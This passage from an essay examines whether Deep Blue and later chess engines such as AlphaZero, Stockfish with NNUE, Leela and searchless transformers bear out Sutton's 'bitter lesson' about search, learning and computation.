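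Three days after the match, The New York Times published *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* by Drew McDermott, an AI researcher from outside computer chess. McDermott (1997) agreed that the machine was not intelligent, because its abilities were so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that it lacked intelligence because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. In his example, if a grandmaster's skill came from comparing the position with 10,000 remembered ones, people would call it insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, but a computer doing the same thing would look as blind as Deep Blue.

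McDermott was answering "many commentators", whom he did not name. People were clearly dismissing brute force in May 1997, but he did not say that any of them built chess programs. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a well-known remark of this kind, saying he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Ensmenger presents this as a response to Deep Blue's victory, but the article he cites dates from 1996, so Hofstadter cannot have been talking about the match Kasparov lost.

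None of these people used the phrase "not a general strategy", though it is a fair paraphrase of McCarthy. If it is meant to describe how most computer-chess researchers reacted, it conflicts with what Schaeffer, Plaat, Berliner and Newborn said at the time.

### IBM's "no"

The AI researcher Richard Korf, who worked on search algorithms at the University of California, Los Angeles, was annoyed for the opposite reason. The FAQ on IBM's match website asked whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence, and IBM's answer was "no". Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, thought the company was treating AI as the simulation of human thought. He pointed out that chess was one of AI's original problems, and that researchers had developed alpha-beta pruning and evaluation functions in the 1950s largely to deal with such problems. He argued that if any techniques deserved to be called AI, these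 did.

Korf blamed the field's reputation. Researchers had been promising a world-champion program within ten years almost continuously since about 1960, and IBM, which saw the matches as marketing, did not want to be associated with a tainted label. He wanted AI researchers to "reclaim" computer chess. He wrote most of the paper before the rematch, for a workshop in July 1997 that also included the papers by DeCoste and by Levinson and Wilkinson. The contents list, AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), includes another paper called "Chess Isn't Tough Enough", so at least some of the doubts were about the game more than the method.

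IBM's publicity presented Deep Blue as a machine with chess knowledge. According to Korf, the website gave some credit to expert systems, programs that apply knowledge gathered from human specialists, and cited the opening book as evidence. Korf objected that an opening book is just a table of moves. A publicity text that circulated on a mailing list in 1997, under the heading *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, compared the machine to a "turbocharged 'expert system'" and said it had more chess information than all but a few masters. But its example was a database of grandmaster openings, from which readers would not have learned much about the evaluation function.

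IBM's secrecy probably did more to spread the simple picture of Deep Blue as brute force. DeCoste complained before the rematch that the team had published so little about its methods that many people equated Deep Blue with brute force. IBM did release the machine's speed, which was easy to repeat. In August, *The Implications of Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) still mentioned in its introduction that IBM was reluctant to discuss the machine's "knowledge" skills in public. Hsu did not publish his detailed account of the chips until 1999.

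Even so, the role of human chess knowledge was public within a week of the match, when the newspaper article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) reported that the team had taken the machine "to chess school". Sutton, at least, knew about the human-tuned scoring function by 2001.

### Two meanings of "not a general strategy"

The objection could mean that Deep Blue could only play chess, which is true because its chips and features were useless for anything else. It could also mean that Deep Blue's method would fail on other problems, which is harder to judge.

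By 1997, heavy computation had already succeeded in several other games. Chinook, which used search methods first developed for chess, was in effect the world checkers champion before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In bridge, where players cannot see each other's cards, Matthew Ginsberg's program dealt out many possible hands and chose the play that worked best on average. He told Peterson that the simulations "stand in for judgment". His method differs from alpha-beta, but it also replaces human expertise with computation. Backgammon was an exception, because its best programs had learned by playing against themselves.

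Critics usually pointed to Go. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for Go. A Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn on average, compared with 35 in chess. By the newspaper's estimate, a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 plies ahead, even with pruning.

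The number of moves in Go was only part of the difficulty. With ideal pruning, an eight-ply search in Go has to score 2 × 200⁴ − 1 final positions, or about 3.2 billion, slightly fewer than the 3.7 billion for a 12-ply search in chess. A Go machine with Deep Blue's speed could therefore have looked roughly eight plies ahead if its builders had known how to score the positions it reached.

IBM would have needed new chips and a new set of features to build a Go version of Deep Blue. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning in chess, but it works less well in Go, where the stones are all alike, there is no king, and a single stone can decide whether an opponent can capture a large group. Fotland's Go program recognised about 1,100 patterns and used some 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, to narrow the choice to five or ten moves, but it still played far below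 expert level.

So researchers could have reused the search algorithm for Go, but not the chess knowledge, which fits Sutton's argument fairly well. DeCoste had a similar concern before the rematch. When he heard that the team was concentrating on knowledge, he wondered whether it would be the "unscalable and chess-specific" sort that had made earlier work easy to dismiss. But the critics were right that search alone would not be enough to master Go. Alpha-beta search is of little use without a decent evaluation function, and in 1997 the way to get one for a game like chess was still largely to write it by hand. Peterson reports that the self-learning that had worked in backgammon had generally done less well in chess, checkers, Othello and Go.

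Hsu saw the same limits in 1999. He named shogi, or Japanese chess, as a prime candidate for the skills his team had developed, because it resembled chess but was more complex. He thought Go might be well beyond a computer's reach in the near future. By 2007 he was proposing to tackle Go by brute force too, according to *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, a press release reprinted by Reliable Plant. The release said the AI community had long derided the method as a "copout". AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, searched ahead, but it examined only selected moves and judged positions with a neural network trained on games.

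## What later chess programs show

The evidence for Claim E, the long-run claim, has to come from the years after Deep Blue. For the next twenty years, the best chess programs kept its basic design. Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, used alpha-beta search and a weighted sum of hand-written features to win the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading contest between programs. In December 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a program that broke with this design.

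### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program given the rules of chess but no advice on how to play well. AlphaZero uses a neural network in place of a hand-written evaluation function. The network is a mathematical function whose millions of weights all come from training. For each position, it produces a probability for each move and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

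AlphaZero uses these numbers to guide Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, it follows one line of play at a time, favouring moves that have a high probability, have scored well so far and have had few visits. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and AlphaZero adds that value to a running average for each move in the line. After many passes, it plays the move with the most visits.

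The weights start out random. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, with 800 passes for each move, and records the result, z, as +1, 0 or −1. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, plus a small penalty on large weights:

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

Here pₐ is the network's probability for move a, and πₐ is the share of the search's visits to that move. Suppose the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training reduces it by raising the value. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent but the search spent 60 per cent of its visits there, the second term raises the probability towards 60 per cent. The search therefore gives the network better targets, and the improved network makes the next search more selective.

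The team tested AlphaZero against Stockfish twice. ChessBase's *The future is here* gives the score of the first match as 64–36. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the second a year later in the *Science* paper *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. This match was longer, and its conditions were closer to those of a computer championship.

| | 2017 paper | 2018 paper |
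|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Positions a second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions a second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

AlphaZero scored 64 per cent in the first match and 57 per cent in the second, equivalent to leads of about 100 and 50 rating points. The second result is the better guide, because the first match allowed a fixed minute per move, so the programs could not spend longer on difficult moves.

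AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as its opponent, Stockfish, and about a two-thousandth as many as Deep Blue. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. These results support the "learning" half of Sutton's thesis much more directly than they support "massive, deep search". AlphaZero still needed a lot of computation, because each position had to pass through a large network. Training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for nine hours to generate 44 million games, which would have taken a single chip about five years.

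AlphaZero learned in training some of the knowledge that Deep Blue's builders had written by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that it discovered common human openings, king safety and pawn structure for itself.

AlphaZero is also partial evidence against the old criticism that methods that win at chess are not general. The same algorithm and network design, with almost the same settings, beat the champion program Elmo at shogi and an earlier DeepMind program at Go. Only the method is general, though, since the team trained a separate network for each game and, as Plaat points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

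### How Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish kept improving after 2017, which suggests that hand-written chess knowledge had not reached a plateau. In the release notes for Stockfish 11, which came out about two years after the first AlphaZero match, the developers rated it 150 points above the version AlphaZero had beaten. That gain is larger than AlphaZero's lead in either match, although a program's gains over its own older versions often shrink against other opponents. The notes do not separate better evaluation from better search, so the evaluation alone may have been closer to its limit than the overall gain implies.

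By then Stockfish had a strong rival in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that was based on AlphaZero's design and learned chess by playing against itself. Stockfish, still using its hand-written evaluation, beat Leela 53.5–46.5 in the TCEC final that ended in July 2020, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

A few weeks later, on 6 August, the developers added a neural network to Stockfish anyway. The design came from shogi programs, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". A typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of starting again. This lets an ordinary processor run the network quickly. Stockfish uses the network's output in the same alpha-beta search as before.

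Stockfish's developers compared its hand-written evaluation with the neural network in 60,000 very fast games and found that the network added about 93 Elo points. In another 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads, it added 89. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reports that the new version searched about half as many positions a second. The better evaluation more than made up for the slower search. Silver and colleagues had noted in 2017 that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had never been able to compete with those using faster, hand-written evaluation functions, but Stockfish's network version did so three years later.

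At first, much of the network's knowledge came indirectly from people. The developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, each produced by a search. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), these evaluations came from an earlier Stockfish that used human chess knowledge. For Stockfish 14, in July 2021, the developers combined billions of Stockfish's evaluations with billions from Leela, a program that learned by self-play. For Stockfish 19, in 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions and had a Leela network rescore all of them, so Stockfish now learns its evaluation from Leela.

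Stockfish's developers kept the hand-written evaluation in the program until July 2023. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) reproduces their reasons for deleting it. They thought it was probably the best of its kind, but it made up about a quarter of the code and no longer mattered for playing strength. They had also hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but had not. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024.

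That release also had a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to evaluate, a shortcut similar to the quick estimate on Deep Blue's chips. The developers removed it in Stockfish 19 because it had evaluated some positions badly. The last part of Claim E therefore holds for evaluation, because learning replaced the hand-written version, but the plateau before that is much harder to find.

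### Breunig's objection

In August 2025 the writer Drew Breunig argued in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* that Stockfish undermines Sutton's lesson. He considered Leela a true example of the lesson because it learned chess from the rules alone, on an enormous scale. Stockfish's developers then trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's, put it inside their specialised search and "crushed Leela overnight" with a program that can run on a phone.

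Stockfish's match results changed little when it added a small network. It won the July 2020 final without one, and in the next final, with one, it beat Leela 54.5–45.5, only one point better than before. Leela was improving too, so this doesn't contradict the gain of about 90 rating points that the developers measured. But because Stockfish had already won without the network, the network cannot explain why it was ahead in the first place.

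Breunig is right that Stockfish is winning. In April 2026 it won its twelfth TCEC title in a row, beating a newcomer called Reckless 59–41. Leela did not reach the final.

A defender of Sutton can reply that Stockfish now runs on his two methods, search and learning, because a learned evaluation has replaced the hand-written one. Stockfish also still relies on heavy computation. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second, about four times Deep Blue's average. Its small network needs little computation to run, partly because Leela's larger networks have already used a lot of computation to evaluate the training positions.

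This reply is persuasive on evaluation, but it leaves out how much of the search people still design. Silver and colleagues described the search rules in Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero beat. One of them, null-move pruning, tests what happens if a player passes. If the player's position is still good enough after the opponent gets a free move, the program skips the line, because a real move is nearly always better than passing. Futility pruning skips moves that could not raise the score enough to matter. Late-move reductions search less deeply after moves that look unpromising. Other rules search further after checks or decide which captures to try first.

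Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these shortcuts can miss the best move, so they depend on human judgement about which risks are worth taking in chess. Developers are still adding to them. For Stockfish 18, they refined a rule called "Correction History", which adjusts evaluations based on patterns found during the search.

People also choose some of the network's inputs. AlphaZero's inputs describe little beyond the pieces, recent moves and the rules. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. These resemble Deep Blue's features, except that training sets their weights. Stockfish's developers test changes in thousands of games, so they use computation to help decide which human ideas to keep.

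Breunig has a good case against the claim that the most general program must win, but a weaker one against the claim that computation and learning displace hand-written knowledge, because they displaced it in Stockfish's evaluation function.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well a network could play chess without explicit search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This gave them 15 billion scores, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the scores. The network chooses a move by scoring each legal move once and playing the one with the highest score.

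The largest model in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", with 270 million weights, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299. Blitz is fast chess, and Lichess uses its own rating pool, so these ratings aren't comparable with Deep Blue's 2875.

The model still depended on search, because it had learned from searches that Stockfish ran before the game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper from the Leela project, describes this as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer.

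Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that shows how much search during play still adds. Leela's value network was rated 2418 on its own, and the full program was rated 2858 with 400 passes of search a move. For AlphaZero the figures were 1992 and 2470. Even the smaller gain, 440 points, corresponds to an expected score of about 93 per cent against the network alone. Making the transformer larger helped less and less. Going from 9 million weights to 136 million added 234 points, but doubling the size after that added only 40. The team suggested that closing the remaining gap to Stockfish might take a better design or better training instead of more scale.

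### Hardware against software

Sutton attributes long-run progress to cheaper computation, so it matters how much of the improvement in chess came from faster machines. Thompson, Ge and Manso, in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), compared the ratings of chess programs over time with the computing power they used. Their results imply that computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings, leaving 12 per cent for other causes, such as better algorithms.

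This method can give hardware credit for software, so the result may support Sutton less strongly than it appears to. If machines became 100 times faster every decade, and better programming helped as much as another 100-fold speedup, ratings would follow computing power almost perfectly. Almost nothing would be left unexplained, even though programmers had supplied half the progress.

Other estimates give software a larger share. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* draws on data up to 2013 from six fields, including chess. It estimates, with low confidence, that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. In 2020 Hippke reported in *Measuring hardware overhang* that the Stockfish of that time could match Deep Blue's rating on a 486 processor from 1994, an ordinary home computer chip.

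If Hippke is right, the hardware needed to beat Kasparov was on sale three years before the match, and the software was missing. But hardware and software are hard to separate here too, because Stockfish's programmers found many of their improvements by playing huge numbers of test games, which nobody could have done on computers of the 1990s.

### How long is "ultimately"?

Nielsen complained that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, but there are now some dates for chess. AlphaZero arrived 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, and Stockfish's developers deleted their hand-written evaluation 26 years after it. Sutton says computing power grows massively in little more than the length of one research project, and both waits were far longer than that.

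Nielsen's guess that Deep Blue would have easily beaten AlphaZero's approach in 1997 is probably right. Silver and colleagues mention NeuroChess, a learning program from 1995, which won only 13 per cent of its games against the free program GnuChess, even though its network had 175 hand-made inputs. Hippke found that neural-network chess programs lose more strength on slow hardware than traditional ones do. AlphaZero's training took 45,000 chip-hours on hardware designed for neural networks, far more computing than any chess team could have obtained in 1997.

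Sutton was writing about the long run and granted that built-in knowledge helps at first, so his thesis would predict a win for Deep Blue over a 1997 version of AlphaZero. This defense is fair, but it makes the thesis difficult to test. People still write Stockfish's pruning rules 29 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and a supporter of Sutton can always say that learning has not replaced them yet.
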